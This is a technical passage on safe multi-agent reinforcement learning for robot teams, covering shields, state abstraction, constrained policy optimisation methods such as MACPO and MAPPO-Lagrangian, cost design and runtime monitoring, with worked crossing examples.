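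El Mqirmi and colleagues claim a guarantee for both training and testing, but they switch the shield off for testing, reasoning that the agents have learned to avoid blocked actions. A neural network can still choose a blocked action in a state it rarely met during training. They suggest that this happened because agents were seldom caught during training, so the others may not have learned to follow the abstract policy after a capture. The test results are good evidence of how these trained agents behave, but the theorem covers the agents only while they follow the abstract policy.

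Work on such shields has continued at Imperial College London, where Goodall, Belardinelli and colleagues list shielding as a research area in their 2026 tutorial.

### One unsafe position in a merged state

The crossing shows what the conditions of the proof rule out. Suppose robot 2 can wait at any of ten positions. Robot 1 can pass safely when robot 2 is at any of the first nine. At the tenth, the front of robot 2 sticks into the crossing, and robot 1 hits it with probability 0.2. An engineer merges all ten positions into one state, "robot 2 waiting", and gives them equal weight. In the merged model, the collision probability when robot 1 goes is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which is below a limit of 0.05.

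The tenth position is also the closest to the crossing, so a robot that stops there gets across sooner. Training may therefore produce a robot that always stops there, which gives a collision probability of 0.2, four times the limit. The equal weights described where robots stopped before training, and training changed where they stop.

The merged state breaks the third condition because it has no option with a collision probability of 0.2 to match what can happen at the tenth position. If robot 2 can't reverse, El Mqirmi and colleagues' algorithm would put the tenth position in a separate group. If robot 2 can reverse, all ten positions may stay together, but the merged state would need separate options for passing safely and for passing with a risk of 0.2. In both cases, a check of every option would find the higher risk. If the tenth position had its own label, such as "in the way", the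 second condition would prevent the merger.

An engineer who merges states by hand can get similar protection by using the most dangerous position instead of the average. The check gives 0.2 and fails, which shows that the state needs splitting. Neither approach helps if the detailed game doesn't include the fact that robot 2 sticks out. All ten positions then behave identically, so the algorithm merges them correctly and the proof holds, but the real robots still collide.

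### Correcting a policy after training

A trained policy may fail in ways that earlier checks did not reveal. *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey, 2023) takes a trained policy and uses Bayesian optimisation to search for starting conditions that lead to a violation. This method chooses each new test based on the results of earlier ones.

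The method corrects the failures in two rounds. The first round trains a second policy on the failed runs, with the original reward and a penalty for violations, and uses that policy to adjust the original one. This works for runs that have a safe route to the goal. For runs that still fail, the second round rewards the agents for staying safe, even if they never reach the goal.

| Task | Failed runs found | After the first round | After the second round |
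|---|---|---|---|
| Two walking robots carry a package | 156 | 8 | 0 |
| Three cars drive as a platoon | 96 | 5 | 0 |
| An ant-like robot walks, with its legs as separate agents | 185 | 32 | 10 |

The last ten runs begin in states that already violate the requirement, so no policy could correct them. The zeros can also be misleading, because a run can count as corrected when the agents give up on the task. In one example, the walking robots stand still and balance the package.

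Gangopadhyay and colleagues searched the corrected walking policy again for 200 rounds and found no violation. They claim no formal guarantee and leave formal verification to future work. The corrections work through rewards, so the policy could still fail in a situation that the search missed. Correcting the existing policy fixed more failures than training a new one from scratch with a penalty, and it took less time.

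Besides using a failed run to correct the policy, an engineer can replay it in the verified model. If the model doesn't allow the run, either the robots ignored a restriction or the model is wrong. Correcting the policy for that one run would leave the fault in place.

### When a guarantee reaches the policy

A result about the model also holds for the trained robots under these conditions:

1. **The check covers everything the robots may still do.** A proof that one safe strategy exists is enough only if the robots have to follow that strategy.
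2. **The restriction stays in force after training.** Suppose robot 2 ignores the priority rule in one crossing out of 1,000 and enters alongside robot 1. The collision probability is then 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or one collision every five days in a warehouse with 1,000 crossings a day.
3. **Each robot can tell when the restriction applies.**
4. **The abstraction preserves the requirement or overstates the danger.** An average over merged states does neither if training can change how often the robots visit each of them.
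5. **The detailed model stays accurate as the robots learn.** The priority rule prevents joint entry altogether, so changes in speed and braking affect it less. The rule that lets empty robots enter together relies on their measured risk of 0.04, which such changes may alter.

A cost limit or a penalty doesn't meet the second condition, because it leaves every action available. With either one, the robots' safety depends on how well the training algorithm works.

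## Training policies under a safety limit

Under a cost limit, the training algorithm has to find the policy with the highest return among those that stay within the limit. For a constrained Markov game, the problem is to

maximise J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]
subject to Jⱼⁱ(π) ≤ cⱼⁱ for every robot i and each of its costs j.

J(π) is the team's expected discounted reward under the joint policy π, and Jⱼⁱ(π) is the expected discounted total of robot i's cost j. Nobody can calculate these totals exactly for neural-network policies in a large warehouse, so the algorithm estimates them from sampled runs, usually in a simulator, and changes the policies a little after each batch of runs.

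### From a collision probability to a cost

A checked requirement such as `P<=0.01 [ F "collision" ]` limits a probability, whereas c limits an expected total cost. To make the two match, the engineer assigns a cost of 1 to the first collision and then ends the run. Every run then costs either 0 or 1, so the average cost is the collision probability. If runs continued after a collision, a run with three collisions would cost 3. The game of Gu and colleagues assigns the cost in the collision state, so the run has to last one step longer.

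Ending the run at a collision can give robots an incentive to crash. If the reward subtracts 1 for each step of delay, a collision stops the subtraction, so robots stuck in a jam may get a higher total reward by crashing. The engineer can prevent this by subtracting the remaining delay from the reward at the moment of the collision.

Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, convert richer requirements into constraints on expected reward. They translate a temporal-logic formula about finite runs into an automaton, a small machine that reads each state's labels and ends in an accepting state only if the run satisfies the formula. For `!"collision" U "done"`, the automaton needs three states: under way, succeeded and failed. The engineer adds the automaton's state to the game's state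 and gives a reward of 1 for ending in "succeeded". The expected total of this reward equals the probability of satisfying the formula, and the constraint keeps it at 0.99 or more.

These conversions are exact only without discounting. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 adds only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134 to the cost. If all the collisions happen around then, a policy can meet a limit of 0.01 with a true collision probability of 0.01/0.134 ≈ 0.075. Training can even meet the limit by shifting the risk to later in the run.

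The simplest remedy is to leave the cost undiscounted, as *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) does, so that a violation counts the same whenever it happens. If the algorithm requires discounting, the engineer can tighten the limit. With runs of at most 200 steps, every collision counts for at least 0.134, so a limit of 0.00134 keeps the true probability of a collision to at most 0.01. For collisions in the first few steps, this limit is about seven times stricter than necessary.

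### Advantages, trust regions and line search

A learner uses a batch to estimate the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. As an example, suppose the reward temporarily includes collisions again, and in one round at the crossing the team earns 1 if exactly one robot goes, −2 on average if both go, and 0 if both wait. Each robot currently goes with probability 0.2, so the expected return is 0.32 × 1 − 0.04 × 2 = 0.24. If robot 1 goes, the expected return is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The advantage of going is therefore 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16.

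The algorithm has to estimate advantages from runs. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return V(s) from each state, and compares these predictions with what happened. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the prediction errors at successive steps:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)
Âₜ = δₜ + γw·δₜ₊₁ + (γw)²·δₜ₊₂ + …

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the estimate uses only the next reward and relies on the critic for the rest. At 1, it uses every later reward, including noise from events unrelated to the action. The same calculation with costs in place of rewards gives cost advantages.

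An advantage describes a change to the current policy, so it becomes unreliable once the policies have changed a lot. A trust region limits how much each update can change them. The usual measure of change is the KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), between the old action probabilities p and the new ones q. If a robot goes with probability 0.5, raising that probability to 0.6 gives a divergence of 0.02, and raising it to 0.9 gives 0.51.

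The algorithm calculates its update from approximations, so it tests the result before accepting it. A backtracking line search tries the full step, then perhaps half of it, then a quarter, and accepts the first step that raises the estimated return and keeps the estimated cost within the limit.

### Updating the robots in turn

In the example, robot 2 also has an advantage of 0.16 for going. If both robots respond fully to their advantages at the same time, both always go, and the return falls from 0.24 to −2. But if robot 1 changes first and robot 2 responds to robot 1's new policy, robot 2 waits, because the return is 1 if it waits and −2 if it goes.

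Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), from Gu and colleagues, updates the robots one after another in a random order. It relies on a way of splitting the joint advantage, here for two robots:

A(s, a¹, a²) = A¹(s, a¹) + A²(s, a¹, a²)

For "robot 1 goes, robot 2 waits", this is 0.16 + 0.6 = 0.76, which is the return of 1 minus the average of 0.24. The split works for any form of reward because robot 2's share is calculated given robot 1's action.

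Averaging the two shares over the new policies gives L¹ and L², which predict the improvement from data collected under the old policies. The prediction is less accurate the more the policies change, so the guaranteed improvement includes a penalty:

J(new) ≥ J(old) + [L¹ − νD¹] + [L² − νD²], with ν = 4γ·max|A| / (1 − γ)².

D¹ and D² are the largest KL divergences, over all states, between each robot's old and new policies. Each robot in turn maximises its own bracketed term. That term is 0 if the robot keeps its old policy, so its maximum can't be negative and the return can't fall.

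Each robot's new policy must satisfy a cost limit. The robot's old cost, the predicted change in that cost, and similar penalties for its own policy change and those of the robots before it must add up to no more than this limit. Its policy change must also be small enough to keep the other robots within their limits.

### What the theorem promises and what the networks deliver

Gu and colleagues' guarantee for every iteration assumes exact advantages in every state, and its safety part also requires the starting policy to satisfy the limits. The penalty makes progress very slow. At γ = 0.99, the penalty coefficient ν is about 39,600 times the largest advantage, and a robot that chooses to go with probability 0.5 could change that probability by at most about 0.0025 in one update.

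The practical version of MACPO drops the penalties and limits the average KL divergence over the sampled states instead. It then finds the change Δ in a robot's network parameters by solving a simpler problem:

maximise gᵀΔ subject to d + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

Here, g and b are the gradients of the return and the cost, d is the current cost minus the limit, H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows, and δ is the size of the trust region. The return and cost are approximated linearly and the KL divergence quadratically, so the new policy may exceed the cost limit even if every estimate is exact.

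Another problem arises when one robot's cost depends on what another does. Suppose a run at the crossing lasts one round, each robot goes with probability 0.5, and a collision gives each robot a cost of 1. Without discounting, the expected cost is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. With a limit of 0.06, either robot can raise its probability to 0.6 if the other stays at 0.5, because 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06. But practical MACPO calculates both changes from the old policies, so each robot uses the whole margin and the expected cost rises to 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072, which is over the limit.

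The penalties in the full algorithm are supposed to prevent this, but the lemma behind the theorem has a gap. In the same crossing, with γ = 0.5 and the collision counted one step later, robot 1 has a cost of 0.025. Robot 2 then raises its probability to 0.6, and robot 1 changes nothing. The lemma limits robot 1's new cost to 0.0291, but the true cost is 0.030. The effect on robot 1's cost is proportional to the size of robot 2's change, while the penalty grows roughly with the square of that size, so the penalty doesn't cover small changes. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is so large that the overshoot in this example stays below one in a million. The gap therefore matters less than the practical version's lack of any penalty.

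Estimating the collision probability from sampled runs adds further error. With a limit of 0.01 and batches of 100 runs, a policy exactly at the limit averages one collision per batch. A policy with a true collision probability of 0.03 will produce at most one collision in about a fifth of batches, and will then appear to meet the limit.

### Lagrange multipliers

MAPPO-Lagrangian, the other algorithm that Gu and colleagues propose, replaces the hard constraint with a penalty. It maximises the return minus λ times the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. The Lagrange multiplier λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls, though never below 0, while the cost is under it.

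In the one-lane aisle, rushing earned 9.5 and caused 0.05 collisions, while waiting earned 8 and caused none. The two are equally good at λ = 1.5/0.05 = 30, the penalty that the designer previously had to find by hand. Always rushing is best below 30, and always waiting is best above it, so the policy may swing back and forth as λ changes. The best policy within the limit is to rush one time in five. Kalagarla and colleagues allow for this with mixed policies, in which one of several fixed policies is chosen at random before each run.

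MAPPO-Lagrangian is easier to run because it needs only gradients and avoids H, which has 100 million entries for a network with 10,000 parameters. It replaces the KL limit with clipping, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that MAPPO-Lagrangian takes less computing time than MACPO on most challenging tasks but doesn't guarantee that hard constraints are met. In Gu and colleagues' pseudocode, λ restarts from 0 at each robot's turn. They used five gradient steps in their experiments, which they acknowledge can be too few early in training. Zheng and colleagues instead carry λ over from one iteration to the next.

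Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots whose limbs or arms had separate policies. Over five random seeds per task, both algorithms brought costs close to zero, even from unsafe starting policies. The methods without constraints largely violated the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, but MACPO's costs fell more steadily.

### When both robots share one policy

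Engineers often train a single network and copy it to every robot, so that every robot's experience improves the same policy. At the crossing, this can make a safe solution impossible to learn. Suppose each robot observes only that it and another robot are at the crossing. Each then goes with the same probability x, independently of the other.

In a given round, both go with probability x², and at least one goes with probability 2x − x². The rounds in which both wait change nothing, so the probability that the robots eventually collide is

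0.2 · x² / (2x − x²) = 0.2x / (2 − x),

and the average number of rounds until a robot moves is 1/(2x − x²).

| x | Collision probability | Average rounds until a robot moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.022 | 2.8 |
| 0.095 | 0.010 | 5.5 |

With a limit of 0.01, the robots therefore wait 5.5 rounds on average and still collide one time in a hundred. The verified joint strategy sends one robot across immediately, with no risk. No training algorithm can find that strategy here, because the shared policy can't represent "robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits".

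Adding a robot's number or absolute position to its observations is enough to tell the two robots apart. Giving each robot its own network, as MACPO does, also works, and Gu and colleagues warn that sharing parameters can lead to worse solutions. Updating the robots in turn then helps them settle into different roles, as when robot 2 learned to wait because robot 1 had already learned to go.

### SCPO line by line

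*Runtime Verification-Based Safe MARL for Optimized Safety Policy Generation for Multi-Robot Systems* presents SCPO, Liu and Li's training algorithm, in 15 lines, most of which have a counterpart in MACPO.

| Lines | SCPO | MACPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Initialise, then loop over iterations and robots | The same, with the robots in random order |
| 5 | Collect experience under partial observation and share observations | Collect runs, with no sharing step |
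| 6–7 | Store the experience in a replay buffer and sample a batch | The same |
| 8 | Estimate advantages with GAE | The same, for rewards and costs |
| 9 | Maximise the return within the cost limit and trust region | The same |
| 10 | Adjust the step by backtracking line search | The same |
| 11 | Make an update that includes intrinsic rewards and safety terms | No counterpart |
| 12 | If the policy breaks the limit, take a recovery step | The same |
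| 13–15 | Close the loops, with a bound on risk in line 14 | Close the loops, with no such bound |

The new parts are in lines 5, 11 and 14. Sharing observations brings the robots closer to MACPO's theory, in which every policy sees the full state, but a policy that learns from shared observations will also need them on the warehouse floor. Intrinsic rewards are bonuses from the training algorithm, for example for visiting unfamiliar states. With them, a guarantee that the return never falls would apply to the altered reward, which may rise while deliveries fall. If line 11 changes the policy, the cost needs to be tested again, because the change comes after the line search in line 10. Line 14 is the bound on risk, which Liu and Li do not explain. The verified game could be used there.

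After updating each robot, MACPO also reweights the next robot's advantages by the ratio of the updated robot's new to old action probabilities. This step is missing from SCPO's description. Without either the reweighting or fresh data after each update, robot 2 would respond to robot 1's old policy, and both might learn to go. An SCPO implementation should therefore include one or the other.

#### The recovery step

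The recovery step in line 12 applies what Liu and Li call a "TRPO step", after trust region policy optimisation, to the cost. It ignores the reward and moves as far as the trust region allows in the direction that reduces the cost. MACPO gives the formula as

Δ = −αʲ √( 2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b ) H⁻¹b,

where the line search sets the factor αʲ.

Suppose that two robots share a policy and each goes with probability x = 0.3, which gives a collision probability of 0.035. The limit is 0.01, and the trust region is δ = 0.01. If the policy has a single adjustable number and the line search accepts every full step, x falls to 0.24, 0.18, 0.14 and 0.09 over four updates, and only the last value meets the limit. If each update uses 1,000 runs, the robots collide about 97 times before the policy meets the limit, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with real robots.

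Gu and colleagues' formula is for problems where each robot has one constraint. If a robot has separate limits on collisions and battery use, a training step that reduces one may increase the other, so the engineer has to decide which violation to correct first or combine the two limits into one.

#### The replay buffer

A replay buffer stores past experience for reuse. It suits methods such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions chosen by an older policy. Trust-region updates require the advantages and costs of the current policy, so old experience can distort them. MACPO's pseudocode also includes a replay buffer, which causes no problem if the program empties it after every iteration so that it holds only the latest batch.

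If the buffer keeps older runs, the estimated collision probability lags behind the policy. In the recovery example, suppose the buffer holds equal numbers of runs from all five values of x. The estimate is then 0.021, although the current policy's probability is 0.0099, and the algorithm keeps reducing x when it no longer needs to. The lag is dangerous when x is increasing. If training had raised x through the same values from 0.09 to 0.3, the estimate would still be 0.021 when the true probability was 0.035. Weighting old runs by how likely the current policies are to produce them can correct this bias, but with many steps and robots, a few runs may dominate the estimate.

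### Dividing a shared cost

When two robots carry a load into a wall, the collision is a team failure, but penalizing every robot equally for it can discourage correct actions. Zheng and colleagues describe three robots pushing a load towards an obstacle, where one needs to steer and the other two should keep pushing. An equal penalty discourages all three, and the team can get stuck.

The method adds a penalty only when a violation becomes worse than any before it in the run. If a load enters a forbidden zone to depths of 2, 5, 3 and 6 cm, the penalties are 2, 3, 0 and 1, which add up to the greatest depth. The method then divides each penalty among the robots in proportion to how strongly each robot's action at that moment influenced the safety margin of the whole run. If the influences are 4, 1 and 1, the first robot receives two thirds of the penalty.

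This requires a simulator that can calculate derivatives of the motion. The calculation also measures only the strength of an influence, so a robot that steers hard away from the obstacle may get as much blame as one that steers towards it. Zheng and colleagues still report 1.6 to 5.1 times as many safe successes as the constrained baselines on a load-carrying task. But their safety limit applies to the average of the worst depth in each run, so an engineer can't set it to a checked collision probability. An average of 1 cm could mean 1 cm in every run or 1 m in one run out of a hundred.

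Lei, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the team's safety margin between two robots instead of dividing the blame. Bayesian optimisation searches for the split that gives the best combination of reward and cost. A robot with a larger share can make bigger changes to its policy and may take the lead. The method also calculates the second robot's cost using the first robot's new policy. In the earlier example with a limit of 0.06, robot 1's rise to 0.6 would use up the margin, so robot 2 would have to stay at 0.5.

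In 30 simulated trials at a gate 1.5 m wide, robots with an equal split arrived 53.3% of the time and collided 6.7% of the time. With the split found by search, all 30 trials succeeded. MACPO with the allocation method added also had no collisions, but its robots arrived only 6.7% of the time. Thirty trials are too few to show that the robots meet a 1% collision limit, because the 95% Wilson interval for zero collisions in 30 trials extends to about 11%.

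### Exploration and rare accidents

MACPO's poor arrival rate fits a criticism by Liu, Yuan and colleagues in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization*. They argue that MACPO's cautious updates restrict exploration, so the robots learn a safe but poor policy. Their algorithm, WCMASAC, adds a reward for randomness in choosing actions. This could make training more dangerous, so they also replace the limit on average cost with one on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes.

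For example, one policy might have a cost of 1 in every run, and another a cost of 100 in one run out of a hundred and 0 in the rest. Both average 1 over all runs, but over the worst 5% of runs the first averages 1 and the second averages 20. If the cost can only be 0 or 1, averaging over the worst 5% adds no information beyond the collision probability, because a probability of 0.01 always gives 0.2. The measure becomes useful when the engineer assigns a higher cost to a collision at full speed than to a gentle bump.

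In six simulated tasks with speed limits, they report that MACPO exceeded its cost limit in all but one, while WCMASAC stayed within the limit in all six and earned more reward. This contradicts Gu and colleagues, who found that MACPO was consistently safe, although they used different tasks and limits. An engineer therefore can't assume that MACPO, or SCPO built on it, will meet a limit on a new task.

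### Limits on averages and limits at every state

All these limits still tolerate some violations. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* requires safety at every state the robots visit. The robots must therefore avoid both collisions and states that make a collision unavoidable. For example, a robot that travels at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 1 m to stop, so it can't avoid a collision if it is 0.8 m from a blocked crossing.

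In the paper, the robots therefore learn to find a controlled invariant set, which is a set of states that they can remain in forever without a violation. Inside the set, they maximise reward using only actions that keep them there. Outside it, they try to reduce the violation. Each robot has one policy for the task and another for finding the safe set.

The robots again improve their policies one at a time to find the safe set. With six robots and five actions each, they compare 30 actions in each state instead of 15,625 joint actions. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no robot can enlarge the safe set by changing its policy alone, although two robots changing theirs together might. The proof assumes that each joint action has exactly one outcome, so it doesn't cover a wheel that sometimes slips. The neural-network version only approximates the method that the proof covers.

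At the crossing, a limit at every state rules out "both go" completely. If the robots share one random policy and can't tell their roles apart, only x = 0 satisfies this limit, and neither robot ever crosses. The fixed priority from the repaired model also satisfies the limit, and it lets both robots cross.

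## Monitoring the robots and checking again during operation

A fixed priority at the crossing is safe as long as the robots obey it and the model describes them correctly. During operation, software has to observe the robots' states, detect when they depart from the model, predict whether the next action could break a requirement, and intervene if it could. Someone also has to decide when to check the model again.

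In *Runtime Verification-Based Safe MARL for Optimized Safety Policy Generation for Multi-Robot Systems*, the only step of Liu and Li's SCPO algorithm that refers to this stage is line 14, the unexplained bound on risk. The line states a goal but gives no quantity to measure, no threshold and no response. It is also inside the training loop, so a program that followed the listing literally would never execute it after training.

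A simple mechanism for this would be a running total of risk. Suppose the robots at the crossing carry no load, so that entering together has a collision probability of 0.04, and the limit is 0.1 expected collisions per day. A traffic controller adds 0.04 to the total each time it lets two robots enter together. After two joint entries the total is 0.08, and a third would bring it to 0.12, so the robots take turns for the rest of the day, which adds no risk in the model. This keeps the expected number of collisions below 0.1, and the probability of any collision is never larger than that expected number. But the 0.04 is an estimate from 2 collisions in 50 trials. The true probability could be 0.13, in which case the two joint entries would add 0.26.

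### Noticing a departure from the model

A single event can reveal some departures from the model. In the crossing model, a robot that goes alone has a collision probability of 0, so one collision by a robot going alone proves the model wrong. To catch such events, a monitor tracks the model's current state and checks after every step whether the model allows what the robots just did.

A change in how often something happens takes longer to detect. Suppose dirt on robot 2's lens raises the rate at which it wrongly reports a clear crossing from 2% to 6%. The monitor can detect this with a cumulative-sum test, which compares each report with robot 1's own record of its position and keeps a score. The score rises by ln(0.06/0.02) ≈ 1.10 for a wrong report, falls by ln(0.98/0.94) ≈ 0.042 for a correct one, and never drops below 0. If the alarm is set at a score of 10.3, a clean lens causes a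 false alarm at most once in about 30,000 crossings on average, or once a month at 1,000 crossings a day.

With the dirty lens, the score rises by about 0.027 per crossing, so the alarm comes after roughly 385 crossings, or nine hours. By then, the expected number of collisions is 385 × 0.06 × 0.2 ≈ 4.6. A lower threshold would trigger the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms. A test like this can show that a check is out of date, but it is too slow to protect the robots.

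Monitors can also cover parts of a system that a model checker can't. Ferrando and Malvone point out that checking whether agents have strategies for their goals is undecidable in general, so no program can answer every such question. They use a model checker on the parts of the model it can handle and combine it with runtime monitors.

### Predicting the next step

To prevent a collision, the software has to predict the result of an action before a robot takes it. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that infers the system's current behavior from recent movements, forecasts the risk of each action, and filters out the unsafe ones. The shield sets its safety margin using conformal prediction, which uses past forecasting errors.

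For example, a shield could record the last 99 errors in its forecasts of a robot's braking distance. If the 95th smallest error is 12 cm, the shield adds 12 cm to the next forecast. That margin is large enough with a probability of at least 95% if the next error arises under the same conditions as the recorded ones. If the floor has just become wet, the margin will be too small until new errors replace the old ones. The paper's proof relates forecasting errors to bounds on the average cost rate, so it doesn't rule out every collision. On simulated tasks with unfamiliar dynamics, the method balanced reward and safety better than the baselines and added only modest running time.

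### One shield for the whole team

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) introduced shields for teams of learning agents. It states requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs and cannot express probabilities or coalitions.

They build a centralised shield from two automata. One coarsely describes how the robots' joint actions change what the shield observes, such as the distance between robots, and the other tracks the requirement. Together, the automata define a game between the team and its environment. A program then computes the winning region, the set of states from which the team can avoid a violation forever. Like the controlled invariant set in the previous section, this region excludes states where a collision is already unavoidable.

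At each step, the shield works as follows.

1. It receives the joint action that the robots have chosen.
2. If the action keeps the team in the winning region, the shield passes it on unchanged.
3. If not, it substitutes a joint action that does, changing as few robots' choices as possible.
4. Each robot whose choice it changed receives a penalty, from which the robot can learn.

At the crossing, the shield has to replace (go, go). Using (wait, wait) would change two choices, while (go, wait) and (wait, go) each change one. The rule therefore makes exactly one robot yield but doesn't determine which, so the engineer has to add a tie-break, such as "robot 1 goes first". If both robots keep choosing to go, robot 1 crosses in the first step and robot 2 in the second. If robots keep arriving on robot 1's side, this tie-break could hold up robot 2 indefinitely, and it would be better to let the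 robot that has waited longest go first.

The shield doesn't account for how likely a collision is. It stops robots from entering together whether the risk is 0.04 or 0.36, so the empty robots can't enter together even under a risk limit of 0.05.

### Several shields that block one another

The computation needed to produce a centralised shield grows exponentially with the number of robots, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues couldn't produce one for more than two agents on their grid maps. They therefore also proposed factored shields, each of which monitors the robots in one region. A robot can cross a border only if the shield for its current region allows it to leave and the shield for the next region allows it to join. Otherwise, the robot takes a default action, such as staying where it is. Because the robot may have to stay, the shield for its current region can't let another robot into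 its square until it has left.

The proof for factored shields covers only safety, so it doesn't rule out a robot waiting forever. Suppose one shield covers the west half of the crossing and another covers the east half, and a robot needs permission from both to cross. Robot 1 arrives from the west and robot 2 from the east, and each shield gives priority to the robot on its own side. When both robots ask to cross, the west shield accepts robot 1 and refuses robot 2, while the east shield does the opposite. Each robot gets only one of the two permissions it needs, so both wait, and the same thing happens at every later step.

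A centralised shield would have sent one robot across. The engineer can also prevent the deadlock by putting the whole crossing in one region or by giving both shields the same priority order.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both kinds of shield on four grid maps with two agents. After 1,000 training episodes, the shielded agents had no collisions on any map.

| Map | Collisions without a shield | Steps without a shield | Steps with a centralised shield | Steps with factored shields |
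|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

Factored shields slowed the agents somewhat on every map, partly because agents have to wait when they change shields. In another experiment, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tried to prevent collisions by raising the penalty for them. With independent learners, this didn't guarantee that collisions would stop, and on two maps the agents stopped pursuing their targets. In two tasks with four agents, unshielded training produced about 207 and 14,419 collisions over 20,000 episodes, while training with factored shields produced none. In the second task, though, the unshielded agents earned more reward.

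Both designs assume that the shields know where the robots are. In *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2019) had already criticised methods that compute every correction at design time, because such methods have to consider all possible behaviour of all agents and require each agent to know the state of every other. They proposed computing the corrections during operation, but *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) warns that computing a safe policy online may be slow. The approach in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* runs a shield in parallel with each agent, partly in response to how conservative LTL shields become when engineers extend them to several agents.

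### Making sure that the robots also deliver

A warehouse robot should not drop a parcel, but it should also deliver it eventually. A shield can't enforce the second requirement by blocking bad actions one at a time, because no single "wait" makes delivery impossible. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, enforce both kinds of requirement on a trained policy. Their shields, called STARs, use a strategy template, which sorts the important actions into three kinds:

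- Unsafe actions, which the robot must never take.
- Co-live actions, which it may take only a finite number of times, such as driving back to the shelf with an undelivered parcel.
- Live groups. If the robot keeps returning to a state where such a group is available, it must keep taking some action from the group.

The shield adjusts the policy's probabilities before the robot chooses an action. It sets the probabilities of unsafe actions to 0. For a co-live action, it subtracts γ for each time the robot has already taken it. For an action in a live group, it adds γ for each visit since the robot last took an action from that group. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, removes any at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again.

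Suppose training has made robot 1 so cautious that it goes only 2% of the time when the crossing is clear. The engineer puts "go" in a live group and sets θ to 0.1. The probability of going then depends on how often the robot has already waited:

| Times already waited | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 1 |

The first row is 0 because the policy's own 2% is below the threshold. With γ = 1, "wait" falls below the threshold after nine waits, so the robot has to go. With γ = 0.1, this takes 88 waits, although the robot will almost certainly have gone long before then. On average, it goes at about the third opportunity with γ = 1 and the fifth with γ = 0.1, compared with the fiftieth without the shield.

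γ is the enforcement parameter, and an operator can change it while the robot is working. A low value leaves more decisions to the trained policy, and a high value suits urgent goals, such as reaching a safe zone after an alarm. If the robot starts in a state from which it can meet the requirement, Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy will meet it. They don't need the transition probabilities for this, but they do need to know every transition that can occur.

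They tested the shields on three simulated tasks:

- In 383 random grids, a robot had a policy that maximised reward and a separate region that it had to keep visiting. Raising γ increased the visits and reduced the reward, especially when the region was far from the best rewards. Simply adding randomness to the policy produced far fewer visits for a similar reward.
- In a cooking game with two agents, they measured the cost of computing the shield. The largest model had 2.2 million states and took about an hour.
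- A simulated lunar lander, trained only to land safely, had to reach a randomly placed pad. It did so in 10.5% of 200 runs without a shield, 31% with a safety shield and 87% with STARs. The shield used a 60 × 60 grid in place of the lander's real dynamics, so the proof doesn't apply to this result.

Although the cooking game has two agents, the theory covers only one decision-maker. An engineer can apply it to a robot team by treating the team as one player whose actions are joint actions. This gives a centralised shield, with the same need for shared information and the same growth in the number of states. Anand and colleagues don't provide shields that robots could run independently.

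### A model that follows the production cell

A shield can use a model that follows the current state of the robots. Wete, Greenyer and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Robot Motion and Task Planning in Automotive Production*, built one for a cell where four robots make twelve spot welds on the underside of a car. They simulated every pair of paths that two robots might follow at the same time and recorded the potential collisions in a PRISM model, which also includes movement times, the order of the welds, and random interruptions.

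A program runs the model alongside the cell. After each change, it reads which robots are working and which welds are complete, then lists the task assignments the model allows and estimates how long each would take. A learning agent chooses from this list. A robot that fails must return to its base for repair, and the program can give the unfinished task to another robot that can reach the weld.

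Wete and colleagues found no violation of the safety requirements in 2,000 simulated cycles. Learning shortened the average cycle by 1.3% compared with random choices from the same list, and by 3.5% when interruptions occurred. However, all the methods they compared relied on the PRISM model, so the cycles couldn't reveal a collision the model leaves out.

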